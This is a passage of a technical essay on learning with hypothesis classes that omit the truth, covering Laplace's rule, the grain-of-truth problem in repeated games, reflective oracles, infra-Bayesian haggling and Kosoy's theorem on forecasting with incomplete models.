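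Even on the doubling runs, Laplace's rule does about as well as the best hypothesis it considers, as one might hope of a Bayesian. The rule gives a sequence of N flips with h heads a probability of 1/((N + 1)C), where C is the number of such sequences. No coin gives the sequence more than N + 1 times that probability, so over 1,023 flips the agent's regret, meaning its loss beyond that of the best coin chosen in hindsight, is at most 10 bits. However, no coin predicts this sequence well, so the agent still loses about 940 bits in all, while a forecaster who knew the pattern would lose none.

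The same protection holds for any countable list of hypotheses, each with positive weight, but Ryabko (2019) proved in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* that it can fail for larger classes. He took sequences of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s tends to a fixed value, say 1/3, and gave each sequence its own expert. An expert forecasts 1 with probability 1/3 for as long as the data match its sequence, and after the first mismatch it forecasts only a third symbol, 2. On any of these sequences, the matching expert loses 0.92 bits per symbol, as does a forecaster outside the class that always gives 1 a probability of 1/3. A Bayesian mixture of the experts loses another 0.92 bits per symbol on typical sequences, because it must also identify the expert whose sequence still matches the data. Its total loss of 1.84 bits per symbol is worse than the 1.58 bits it would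 lose by treating all three symbols as equally likely.

Ryabko's result strongly favours Bayesians in the realizable case. However large the class, some mixture of its members does as well as any forecaster on every member, apart from an extra loss that grows only logarithmically with the number of observations. He therefore advises statisticians to enlarge the class until it includes the truth, by treating whatever they don't understand as an arbitrary sequence. For instance, a process might be predictable only after rain and arbitrary the rest of the time.

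This comes close to a partial hypothesis, but Ryabko then puts a prior over the enlarged class and ends up with a single distribution. His theorem is a serious argument that an agent doesn't need sets of distributions if it only forecasts and is scored by its average log loss. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable prior exists. It doesn't provide a way to find one or establish whether the agent could compute with it.

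### Why the truth is missing

Gelb's doubling sequence is easy to describe, and an agent could add it to its class of hypotheses. Solomonoff induction, an idealised scheme that no computer can run, includes every computable sequence from the start. The case for infra-Bayesianism depends on the stronger claim that an agent in the real world can't repair its class this way.

An agent that treats all possible environments as equally likely cannot learn, so it must work with a narrower class. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy argued that this class will leave out the exact description of the world, because the agent must be able to run its hypotheses and the world contains the agent. Gelb uses the term "irreflexivity" for an agent's inability to hold a hypothesis more complex than itself. Kosoy gave Filan the everyday example that nobody can tell you what you are about to do, because you might hear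 the prediction and do the opposite.

We can make this precise for coin flips. Imagine a machine that runs a copy of the agent and produces whichever side the copy considers less likely, or heads if there is a tie. Against Laplace's rule, the machine produces strict alternation. Whatever the agent, it gives each of the machine's flips a probability of at most 1/2, and so gives the first n flips at most 2^(−n). If it had a hypothesis with weight w that described the machine exactly, it would have to give those flips a probability of at least w. For large n both can't hold, so the machine is never in the agent's class. A bigger agent could include it, but there is another machine that defeats the bigger agent. (Agents that try to model each other run into a similar difficulty.)

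In a comment on Gelb's post, Vinayak Pathak objected that a learner doesn't always need to run its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function assigns a whole number to every graph (a set of points, some of them linked). The number is either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked (a clique) or the size of the largest group in which no pair is linked (an independent set). No known algorithm computes either number efficiently on large graphs. But a learner that can choose its questions can identify the function by asking for its value on a graph of n points in which every pair is linked. If the answer is n, the function measures cliques, and if it is 1, the function measures independent sets. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class of hypotheses, but conceded that he might be using "learning" in a different sense from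 Gelb's.

Another commenter granted the point but considered it mostly irrelevant. The commenter argued that, outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Avoiding non-realizability would require a class that people can specify without already knowing everything about the universe, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. The commenter found this extremely implausible.

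Standard learning theory partly supports Pathak. When the task is to sort cases into two groups using random examples, a class of hypotheses is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024) explain in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*. The VC dimension, a property of the class as a whole, is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. But the theorem allows the learner unlimited computing power. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a class, due to Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, that has a small VC dimension but, under cryptographic assumptions, takes far more examples to learn when computing time is limited.

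The claim that an example is contrived can also be made mathematically precise. Researchers had found classes that are learnable in principle but not by any computer program. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor proved that, under mild assumptions such as that a program can list the class, no such example can be natural, in a technical sense borrowed from computability theory. Their theorem concerns whether a learning program exists, not how fast it runs or how much computation its hypotheses require. So it shows how one might defend the reply to Pathak, but doesn't prove it correct.

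Pathak is right that an agent can identify a hypothesis it can't run, but his learner gains only a limited benefit from doing so. Shown a new graph with a thousand points, it knows how the answer is defined but has no feasible way to compute it. An agent that must forecast the next flip, or choose an action by its consequences, needs the actual number. His example therefore refutes the claim that nobody can learn from hypotheses they can't evaluate, but it doesn't show that such hypotheses can supply exact forecasts. The learner can still bound the answer. If it finds a clique of 12 points, it knows that the answer is at least 12, and a partial hypothesis can express that kind of constraint.

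Omitting the truth from an agent's hypotheses can also be harmless. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that no efficient test can distinguish from fair coin flips. Pathak, in *Paper Review*, goes through the proof that no efficient program can compute the exact probability of each string, since such a program would itself be a test. An agent that treats the bits as fair flips has a false hypothesis, but no opponent with ordinary computing power can profit from the error. The computational argument makes it very likely, though only as a judgement of plausibility, that an agent's class omits the exact truth about an open world. It doesn't establish whether the omission will be harmful, as with the doubling runs, or harmless, as here.

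### An interval in place of the limit

Frequentists define the probability of heads as the limit of its relative frequency, but in the sequence of doubling runs, that frequency has no limit. Kosoy considers this normal, because a limit would require an endless series of identical experiments, and in practice we get at best a long series of similar ones. She has suggested that infra-Bayesianism arguably solves the problem by replacing the limit with the convex hull of all the limit points, the smallest convex set that contains them.

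A limit point is a value that the frequency of heads comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. Here 1/3 and 2/3 are both limit points. So is every number between them, because the N-th flip changes the frequency by at most 1/N, and the frequency therefore passes ever closer to each intermediate value as it moves back and forth. The set of limit points is the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. Unlike the two farmers or the bettors at Ellsberg's urn, two observers who could see the whole sequence would arrive at the same interval whatever their attitude to risk.

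The hull adds nothing with two outcomes, but it can with three. Suppose A, B and C take turns in runs, each twice as long as the last. At the end of each long run, their shares are close to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 in some order, and between these points the shares trace the outline of a triangle. The hull fills in the triangle, including the point where each share is 1/3, which the frequencies never approach. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) makes the general objection that convex hulls let in distributions that conflict with the evidence and can make an agent needlessly indecisive. This objection doesn't apply to the maxmin rule, because adding averages to a set never changes its worst case.

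Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) develop the same idea in detail in *Towards a strictly frequentist theory of imprecise probability*. They show that the limit points of diverging frequencies determine a coherent set of highest expected values, the counterparts of the lowest expected values that a maxmin agent uses. Conversely, if there are finitely many possible outcomes, they construct sequences whose limit points match a set chosen beforehand.

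Nobody sees a whole infinite sequence, so an observer has to estimate the interval. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes a method that Peter Walley and Terrence Fine proposed in 1982. The observer discards the early frequencies and takes the lowest of the rest as the lower probability, moving the cut-off later as the data grow. After 63 flips of the doubling sequence, an observer who discards the first seven frequencies finds an interval from 0.333 to 0.677. An observer who keeps only the later half of the frequencies can miss part of that range. After 42 flips, for example, the frequencies from flips 21 to 42 give an interval from 0.50 to 0.68. The width of the interval on finite data therefore still depends on where the observer puts the cut-off.

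The interval is reliable about long-run averages. A gambler who buys a one-dollar ticket on heads before every flip, at 33 cents each, is never behind at the end of a run, and 33 cents is the highest whole-cent price that guarantees this. The interval gives almost no information about the next flip. Someone who knows the pattern gives heads a probability of 0 or 1 each time, and neither number is in the interval. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) separates irregularity in the aggregate from local irregularity. The doubling runs are irregular only in the aggregate, because the averages never settle down even though almost every flip has the same result as the one before it.

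This matters when someone else chooses which flips to bet on. An agent that applies the maxmin rule to the interval on every flip will refuse an even bet on either side, which is wiser than what Laplace's agent does. But it will pay 33 cents for a ticket on heads just before a run of tails, and an opponent who offers tickets only at those moments will take its money every time. To be safe against such an opponent, the agent would need the interval from 0 to 1.

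The sequence determines the interval only once the observer has decided to count heads. An observer who instead counts how often a flip repeats the previous one gets a frequency that converges to 1, so her interval is a single point. The first 1,023 flips contain only nine changes of side, so the forecast "same again" is wrong nine times in 1,022. Both observers derive their sets from the same flips rather than from their tastes, but the second can predict nearly every flip because she chose to count repeats.

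## Two players who must predict each other: the grain-of-truth problem

The coin sequences in the last case did not depend on the forecaster, except for the one produced by a machine built to contradict it. In a game, an opponent with ordinary motives can also act against a player's predictions. In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if the pennies match, and Ben wins a dollar from Ann if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the only Nash equilibrium of this game, both players choose heads with probability 1/2.

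Suppose Ann and Ben play every day, care only about the current round, and each treat the other as a coin with an unknown bias, starting from a uniform prior. Both then forecast by Laplace's rule. Ann plays the side she expects from Ben, and Ben plays the opposite of the side he expects from Ann. A player whose forecast is exactly 1/2 plays heads.

| Round | Ann's forecast of heads from Ben | Ann plays | Ben's forecast of heads from Ann | Ben plays | Winner |
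|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads | 1/2 | Heads | Ann |
| 2 | 2/3 | Heads | 2/3 | Tails | Ben |
| 3 | 1/2 | Heads | 3/4 | Tails | Ben |
| 4 | 2/5 | Tails | 4/5 | Tails | Ann |
| 5 | 1/3 | Tails | 2/3 | Tails | Ann |
| 6 | 2/7 | Tails | 4/7 | Tails | Ann |
| 7 | 1/4 | Tails | 1/2 | Heads | Ben |
| 8 | 1/3 | Tails | 4/9 | Heads | Ben |

Ann then plays runs of 3 heads, 7 tails, 11 heads, 15 tails and so on, while Ben plays 1 head, 5 tails, 9 heads, 13 tails and so on. The runs grow slowly enough that each player's share of heads tends to 1/2, and so do both forecasts. The averages match the equilibrium in the limit, but neither player ever randomises. Before every round, each forecasts close to an even chance of heads, although the other is certain to play one particular side.

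No coin with a fixed bias produces these runs, so each player's strategy lies outside the other's hypothesis class. Allowing for more complicated opponents doesn't help much. According to the survey *Belief Learning*, if each player believes that the other remembers only the last k rounds, a best response requires remembering more than k rounds.

A diagonal argument shows that the problem is general. Suppose Ann forecasts by any rule that Ben can compute and breaks ties in a fixed way. Ben runs her rule on the moves so far, works out which side she will play, and plays the other, so he wins every round. He does to Ann what the contrary machine did to the coin forecaster, and for the same reason her prior can't give his strategy positive weight.

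Ben makes Ann's beliefs about him false just by having a correct belief about her and acting on it, so he isn't a contrived opponent. But the argument only works if Ann breaks ties in a fixed way. If her forecast is exactly 1/2, she loses nothing by tossing a coin, and Ben then has no definite move of hers to contradict. If both players toss fair coins and each is certain that the other is doing so, both are right.

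### What follows if the beliefs include the truth

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a game forever and discount later payoffs. Each player knows her own payoffs and chooses a strategy for the whole repeated game that is a best response to her private beliefs about her opponent's strategy. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs give positive probability to her opponent's actual strategy, both will eventually predict the course of play accurately, and their play will become arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The term "grain of truth" comes from this condition on the players' beliefs.

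A weaker condition, absolute continuity, is also enough. It requires that any set of possible courses of play with positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. The players' forecasts then become accurate, by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions. Since each player responds optimally to accurate forecasts, the result is an equilibrium almost by definition.

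*Belief Learning* adds that the forecasts need to become accurate only for what actually happens. A player may be permanently wrong about how her opponent would react to a move she never makes. The equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and repeated games usually have a great many equilibria, so the theorem doesn't predict a particular outcome.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which the condition holds. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player believes that the other will cooperate either forever or until some fixed round, unless betrayed first, and will never cooperate again after defecting. The best response to any such belief is to cooperate until the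 other player seems about to defect and then defect forever, which is a strategy of the same kind. The players therefore end up cooperating forever or defecting forever.

If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, the class no longer contains the best responses. A player who thinks she may be facing tit-for-tat can have reason to defect and later cooperate again, and none of the original strategies does that.

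Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave a different proof of convergence and argued that this proof casts doubt on the theorem's relevance. Absolute continuity requires the players to agree from the start about which events are possible, so the theorem assumes much of the coordination one might want it to explain.

### Prediction against optimisation

Open-minded beliefs may not be enough to satisfy the condition, because there is a potential conflict between predicting well and playing optimally. The economist John Nachbar pointed this out in the 1990s, and his *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005) developed it into a theorem about two players with discounted payoffs. The theorem applies to any pair of beliefs and, for each player, any set of strategies that might count as the ones her opponent anticipates. It concerns three properties that these sets might have.

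- Learnability: if both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to predict the course of play.
- CSP, a richness condition: if a set includes a strategy, it also includes certain variations on it. Sets defined by a common limit on complexity satisfy CSP, such as all strategies with a memory of k rounds or all strategies that a computer program can carry out.
- Consistency: each player's set contains a best response to her own beliefs.

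For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs allow all three. If the strategies the players anticipate are learnable and rich enough, neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses. This is true even if the players only come very close to optimising, and even if neither is deliberately hostile. It also holds under every common complexity limit, so giving both players more memory or larger programs won't remove the conflict.

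The theorem still allows learning. Play can converge without consistency, as it does for some variants of Laplace's rule in many games. Beliefs can also be both learnable and consistent if they omit some of the variations that CSP requires, but they must then partly fit the other player's behaviour in advance. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar requires too much, because convergence requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the set. He shows that beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in a class of games that includes coordination games, where players gain by making matching choices.

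Foster and Young (2001) reach a negative result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* by assuming that the players are unsure of each other's payoffs, without restricting the players' beliefs. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are treats such as ice cream and milk shakes, and neither player knows exactly how much the other likes them.

Suppose that Ben expects heads from Ann with probability 0.127. He is willing to randomise only if both sides give him exactly the same expected utility:

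$$0.127\,u(H,H)+0.873\,u(T,H)=0.127\,u(H,T)+0.873\,u(T,T)$$

The first letter in each bracket is Ann's move, and the second is Ben's. If nature draws Ben's utilities from a continuous range, this equation holds with probability zero. Ben has one forecast after each finite history, and there are only countably many finite histories, so the probability that he is ever indifferent is also zero. After each history, he therefore plays one side for certain, and so does Ann. But they can't both predict these moves, because then one of them would want to switch.

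That argument works for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead, under these assumptions:

- The underlying game is a finite, two-player, zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives each available action positive probability.
- Before play begins, nature adds a small random amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution on a short interval. Everyone knows the distribution, but only the player concerned learns her own payoffs.
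- The players optimise exactly, discount the future, and base their forecasts only on the moves they have observed.

If the interval is short enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of her forecasts doesn't tend to zero. Play also doesn't come close to equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that the game is nearly zero-sum, so if both players forecast accurately, neither can expect to gain much. If one of them were almost sure to play a particular side, the other could gain by exploiting that, so both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. That again requires exact indifference, which almost no payoffs allow.

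Foster and Young's result does not contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because the theorem assumes a grain of truth and continuous payoffs rule that out. If the payoffs come from a finite list, the actual ones have positive probability, and players who learn to predict the course of play can approach an equilibrium of the actual game. Foster and Young's proof also depends on exact optimisation. *Belief Learning* reports that a variant of Laplace's rule in which players optimise only approximately, giving less weight to small differences in expected gain, converges to approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game, including Ann and Ben's game of matching pennies.

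### An oracle that tosses a coin

The strongest objection to the infra-Bayesian argument is that realizability can be restored. Leike and colleagues constructed a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the strategies of optimal players who reason about the whole class. These players consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can use random numbers and consult the same oracle.

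A question consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (It also has some freedom when a program might never produce an output.)

A program can ask the oracle whether the program's own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

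- If 1 − q is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, so q is 1 and 1 − q is 0. This is a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, so q is 0 and 1 − q is 1. This is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer yes half the time, and then q is 1/2 as required.

A device with fixed answers could not answer correctly about this program, but the reflective oracle can, because it randomises where a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Suppose Ann asks the oracle whether Ben is more likely than not to play heads, then plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Ben asks the same about Ann and does the opposite. By the same reasoning, the only consistent answers make both of them play heads half the time. Ben can compute Ann's strategy but not the random outcome that decides her move, so both players can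 have correct beliefs at once.

One strategy still outside the class is to play whichever side Ann is less likely to play, and heads if she is exactly indifferent. If this strategy were in the class, Ann would learn to predict its moves with near certainty and play the matching side, but it would then play the other side by definition. To carry it out, Ben would need to know when Ann was exactly indifferent, which the oracle's answers don't reveal. This gap fits Nachbar's theorem, under which beliefs can be learnable and consistent only if the class leaves out some variations.

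The earlier proof that reflective oracles exist relied on the axiom of choice and gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues proved that there is a limit-computable reflective oracle, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answers, although nobody can be sure at any stage how close the current guess is. The program lists all possible questions. At stage k, it considers tables of answers to the first k questions, with each probability a multiple of 2^(−k), and rejects any table that it can refute by running the programs the questions are about for k steps. Following the tables that can always be extended leads to an oracle in the limit.

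No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, though. If one could, a contrary program could calculate, even if only roughly, the probability that the oracle would answer yes to a question about that program, without consulting the oracle. The program would then always output 0 if the probability was above 1/2 and always 1 otherwise, so no answer from the oracle could be consistent with the program's output. The oracle avoids this diagonal argument only because the programs that consult it cannot compute it.

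Leike and colleagues also considered players who don't know the game itself. Bayes-optimal players can then fail to learn even with a grain of truth, because they avoid actions that might do permanent harm and so never find out whether those actions are safe. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random according to her current beliefs and acts for a time as would be optimal if it were true. If all the players do this, they converge to approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment.

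Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) return to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They say that the 2016 paper, which two of them (Leike and Taylor) co-wrote, did not fully and correctly formulate or prove a solution for ordinary Bayesian players. They prove that in a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over the oracle's class of strategies converge to approximate equilibrium. For unknown games, they still use Thompson sampling. These results are also limit-computable.

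*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach, in which agents predict whole universes that contain them, using a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about that same mixture. Such mixtures exist, but a predictor that gives positive weight to every computable sequence can't itself be computable, for the same reason as in the example of the contrary coin-flipping machine. So this approach doesn't give a runnable program either.

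These constructions show that some rational agents can hold a true model of a world containing others like themselves. Diffractor and Vanessa's argument was about agents that must run their own hypotheses, and it still holds for them. An approximate oracle may be good enough for Ann in matching pennies, because a nearly fair coin is nearly as good as a fair one. But she can't tell which of its answers have settled. If an unsettled answer makes her play heads for certain, an opponent with more computing time can discover this and win.

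*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a 2024 post, raises a second objection. Reflective oracles restore the grain of truth, but all the agents must use the same oracle, and the choice among the enormous number of consistent ones is arbitrary. Suppose that two friends want to meet, and each asks a reflective oracle which of two pubs the other is more likely to visit. It's consistent for both to go to the first pub, for both to go to the second, or for both to toss a fair coin. If the friends consult different oracles, they may go to different pubs, each with a false belief about the other.

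### Constraining the game and leaving the opponent open

An infra-Bayesian player can adopt the partial hypothesis that the pennies and payoffs work as described, without specifying how the opponent will play. The corresponding set contains every possible opponent, including one who computes her forecasts and contradicts them, so the hypothesis is true whoever she plays against.

If Ann plays heads with probability q, Murphy can choose an opponent who always plays tails or one who always plays heads, but must commit to the opponent's move before Ann's coin lands. Ann's worst-case chance of winning is therefore the smaller of q and 1 − q. She does best with q = 1/2, which guarantees that she wins half the rounds on average. This is the equilibrium strategy, and she reaches it without predicting Ben. Two infra-Bayesian players who both reason this way are in equilibrium.

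The rules determine this set, so Ann and Ben can't disagree about it the way the two farmers disagreed about rain. But they can predict very little from it. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, from Kosoy's research stream in the MATS training programme, compares partial hypotheses to Newton's laws, which predict how an object falls but not who will win an election. According to the post, the best payoff a player can guarantee in a two-player game is her maximin payoff, and she can get it knowing only her own rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, she would defect forever and get 1. By the folk theorem, almost any combination of payoffs above the players' guaranteed levels is also an equilibrium outcome of a repeated game when the players are patient, so reaching some equilibrium isn't much of an achievement.

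To do better, Ann needs a partial hypothesis about Ben. Suppose he forecasts by Laplace's rule, as in the table, and she can express only that he plays tails whenever she has played heads more often than tails, and heads whenever she has played tails more often. The hypothesis leaves open what he does when her totals are equal. In those rounds she can toss a coin, which wins half of them on average. Her totals then differ by one, so she knows his next move, matches it, and makes the totals equal again. She is therefore guaranteed to win three quarters of the rounds on average. If she also knew that he played heads when the totals were equal, she could win every round.

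| What Ann knows | Share of rounds she can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The rules only | 1/2 |
| Ben's response to unequal totals | 3/4 |
| Ben's complete strategy | 1 |

A partial model of the opponent is therefore useful even when a complete one is unattainable. How much Ann wins depends heavily on which regularities she can express, as it did for the two birds.

*Fixed points in mortal population games* also studies a setting in which two learners don't have to predict each other individually. Each role in the game has a large population of players, and every round, players drawn at random from the populations meet. Each player remembers what has happened to her, but each round she has a small fixed probability of dying, in which case a newcomer with no memories replaces her. If players survive each round with probability 0.99, they live for about 100 rounds on average.

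The post proves that for any policies the players use, some distribution of memories across the populations stays the same from one round to the next. In this state, the moves a player faces are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the assumption that misled Ann and Ben is true. If the players' policies also learn to respond optimally to such draws, the populations' average play tends to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game as lives grow longer.

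Ordinary Bayesian agents can satisfy this condition, as the post notes, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for infra-Bayesian agents. It also doesn't establish whether populations that start in another state ever approach the steady state.

### Haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which a MATS scholar expanded from a draft by Kosoy, proposes an algorithm for repeated games that aims for more than the guaranteed minimum. It argues that two players who use the algorithm will usually reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection isn't Pareto-optimal, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

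Each player starts with a finite list of partial hypotheses about the other. A hypothesis has a finite number of states, a rule for moving between them, and a list of the moves the opponent might make in each state. Its value is the most the player can guarantee herself if it is true. One hypothesis on every list allows any move at any time, so no evidence can refute it. The player then repeats the following steps.

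1. Discard the hypotheses that the opponent's moves have refuted.
2. Among the rest, find those with the highest value.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its prior weight.
4. Play the best policy for that hypothesis until the opponent's moves refute it.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves that if one of the player's hypotheses is true and has positive prior weight, then in the limit of extreme patience her payoff is at least the value of that hypothesis. She tries the most valuable hypotheses first. As long as a false hypothesis remains unrefuted, the opponent has behaved as it allows, so she earns about its value, which is at least that of the true one. She loses a limited amount each time she switches hypotheses, and she switches only finitely many times. The proof requires that she can always return to a hypothesis's starting state, so that no experiment ruins her prospects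 under another hypothesis. An opponent who never forgives a defection violates this condition.

The player gets this learning guarantee without needing a complete model of her opponent. A second result extends the guarantee to the infinite class of all such hypotheses by giving more patient players longer lists of them.

The argument about two players who both use the algorithm is less secure. In the prisoner's dilemma, both begin with the hypothesis that the other will put up with exploitation, under which they expect a payoff of 3. Both defect, which refutes both hypotheses. They then move on to hypotheses under which they expect gradually lower payoffs. In many of these, a certain sequence of moves acts as a password, after which the opponent will cooperate for as long as the player does. If both players happen to complete their passwords at the same time, both hypotheses are confirmed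 and the players go on cooperating.

The post conjectures that this happens with probability tending to 1 as the lists grow, if the game has a single Pareto-optimal outcome and passwords of varied lengths keep a fixed share of the prior weight. For other two-player games, it conjectures that either the players end up close to a Pareto-optimal outcome, or one of them gets only her guaranteed minimum while the other plays a best response to her. It argues for both conjectures informally but doesn't prove them.

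The outcome also depends on the priors. If one player has somewhat fewer ambitious hypotheses than the other, she will probably cooperate all the time while the other sometimes defects. If she has far fewer, her demand may fall to 1 while the other player still demands more. They could then settle on payoffs of 1 and 2.5, but according to the post, both are more likely to get 1, because the hypothesis that allows everything is simple and can't be refuted. With three or more players, some of them can form a coalition at the expense of the rest, and the post gives an example in which the haggling stops at an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal.

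The proposal helps Ann and Ben little. In matching pennies, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal and the conjecture rules none of them out. The hypotheses also contain no probabilities, so an opponent who tosses a fair coin fits only those that allow both of his moves. In this simplified model, the opponent's move may even depend on the player's move in the same round, so Murphy can make Ann lose every time, and the rules of the game no longer guarantee her anything. The post lists an extension to hypotheses with probabilities as an open problem.

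## A sequence whose every second bit is zero: learning from a partial hypothesis

A player in a game has to leave part of her opponent's behavior unspecified, and a learner that only forecasts can face the same need. Suppose a learner watches an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for the learner to compute. The string might begin 10 00 10 10 00 10. The learner can state a rule for the even-numbered bits but can say nothing useful about the odd-numbered ones.

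The corresponding credal set contains every probability distribution over infinite strings that makes a 0 certain at each even place:

$$C=\{\mu : \mu(x_{2k}=0)=1\ \text{for every } k\}$$

C is convex, because if two distributions both give probability 0 to a 1 at every even place, so does every weighted average of them. C is also closed, meaning that if the probabilities that a sequence of distributions in C gives to each finite opening string converge, the limiting distribution is in C too. The probability of a 1 at place 2k is the sum of the probabilities of finitely many opening strings. That sum is 0 for every distribution in the sequence, so it is 0 for the limit.

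C contains the truth no matter what produces the odd bits, because it includes the distribution that puts all its probability on the actual string. This holds even if the odd bits come from a contrary machine like the one that defeated the coin forecaster, a machine that is never among the learner's complete hypotheses.

Each ticket in the table pays a dollar if the next bit is 0. A maxmin agent's prices for these tickets show how much depends on the rule.

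| Hypothesis | Most the agent pays at even places | Most it pays at odd places | True whatever the odd bits are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth bit is 0 | $1 at every second one, otherwise 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Every second bit is 0 | $1 | 0 | Yes |
| Every second bit is 0, and the rest are fair coin flips | $1 | 50 cents | No |

The agent with the first hypothesis turns down safe tickets because it can express less. The agent with the third hypothesis loses 50 cents at every odd place if all the odd bits are 1.

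### Filling in the odd bits

A Bayesian could try to get the same benefit from a single member of C, such as the distribution in which the odd bits are fair coin flips. This is close to Ryabko's advice to treat whatever one doesn't understand as an arbitrary sequence. On its own, the coin-flip distribution forecasts the even bits perfectly, but in a mixture its weight also depends on how well it predicts the odd bits compared with the other hypotheses.

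Suppose that nine tenths of the odd bits are 1, in a complicated order, and that the learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses. The first is the distribution just described. The second treats all the bits as independent, with a probability of 0.9 for a 1 at odd places and 0.1 at even places. The second hypothesis predicts the even bits worse than the first but the odd bits much better, so after 50 pairs of bits the learner considers it about 500,000 times as probable. The learner's probability for a 0 at the next even place is therefore about 0.9, and it stays there even though every even bit has been 0. The learner rejects the true rule about the even bits because it combined that rule with an unnecessary guess about the odd bits.

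The learner can fix this by having the first hypothesis give the same probabilities as the whole mixture at odd places, instead of those of a fair flip. Its weight then stays the same at odd places, and the odds in its favour grow by a factor of 1/0.9 at each even place. After 50 pairs of bits, the odds are 194 to 1, and the probability of a 0 at the next even place is 0.9995. If the first hypothesis starts with weight w, the learner's total log loss at even places is at most log₂(1/w) bits, which is one bit here.

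Researchers in online learning call such hypotheses sleeping experts, because each forecasts at some times and abstains at others. The sleeping-experts method fully handles this section's example if the learner only needs to forecast the next bit.

### The theorem on incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) covers a much wider range of partial knowledge. Its incomplete models are convex sets of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. The main example is a string in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. A model can also restrict every observation without fixing any. With observations from 0 to 3, one model requires the next number to be odd. With three possible readings, another requires each to have a probability of at least 0.1. This is true of any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading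 30% of the time.

A forecaster is a rule that turns each finite history into a probability distribution over the whole sequence that is consistent with that history. These distributions need not all come from one prior. As the history grows, each incomplete model shrinks to the distributions its members give after conditioning on that history. For C, these are the distributions in which the remaining even bits are all 0.

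The theorem guarantees a forecaster for any countable list of incomplete models. If the true distribution belongs to a model on the list, then with probability 1 the distance between the forecast and that model, updated on the history, tends to zero. The truth may belong to several models at once, and the forecast then converges to all of them. If every odd place divisible by three also holds a 1, and the list includes a model with that rule, the forecaster learns both rules without having to choose between them. Kosoy describes the setting as partially realizable. The environment must satisfy a model on the list but can otherwise be adversarial, and its observations can even depend on the forecasts.

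The theorem's notion of distance needs some care. Every forecast agrees with the bits already seen, so under an ordinary distance between sequences, any two forecasters would come together automatically as the shared history grew. Kosoy therefore rescales the distance at each step so that it measures only differences in the future. In the example of repeated bits, two futures are at distance 1 if they differ in the next bit, 1/2 if they first differ in the bit after that, 1/4 if they first differ one bit later, and so on. The distance between two forecasts is then

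$$d(\mu,\nu)=\sup_f\,\big(E_\mu[f]-E_\nu[f]\big)$$

where f ranges over payoffs that depend on the future, and the largest size of f plus its steepness must not exceed 1. Steepness is the most that f can change per unit of distance between futures. This is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. Two forecasts are close if they put similar prices on every bet that doesn't depend too sharply on the far future.

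If a forecast is within 0.001 of C, it gives a probability of at most 0.017 to at least one 1 appearing in an even position among the next 5 bits. For the next 10 bits the bound is 0.51, and for the next 20 it is useless. As the distance tends to zero, the forecast becomes reliable over any fixed number of bits, but never over the whole future at once.

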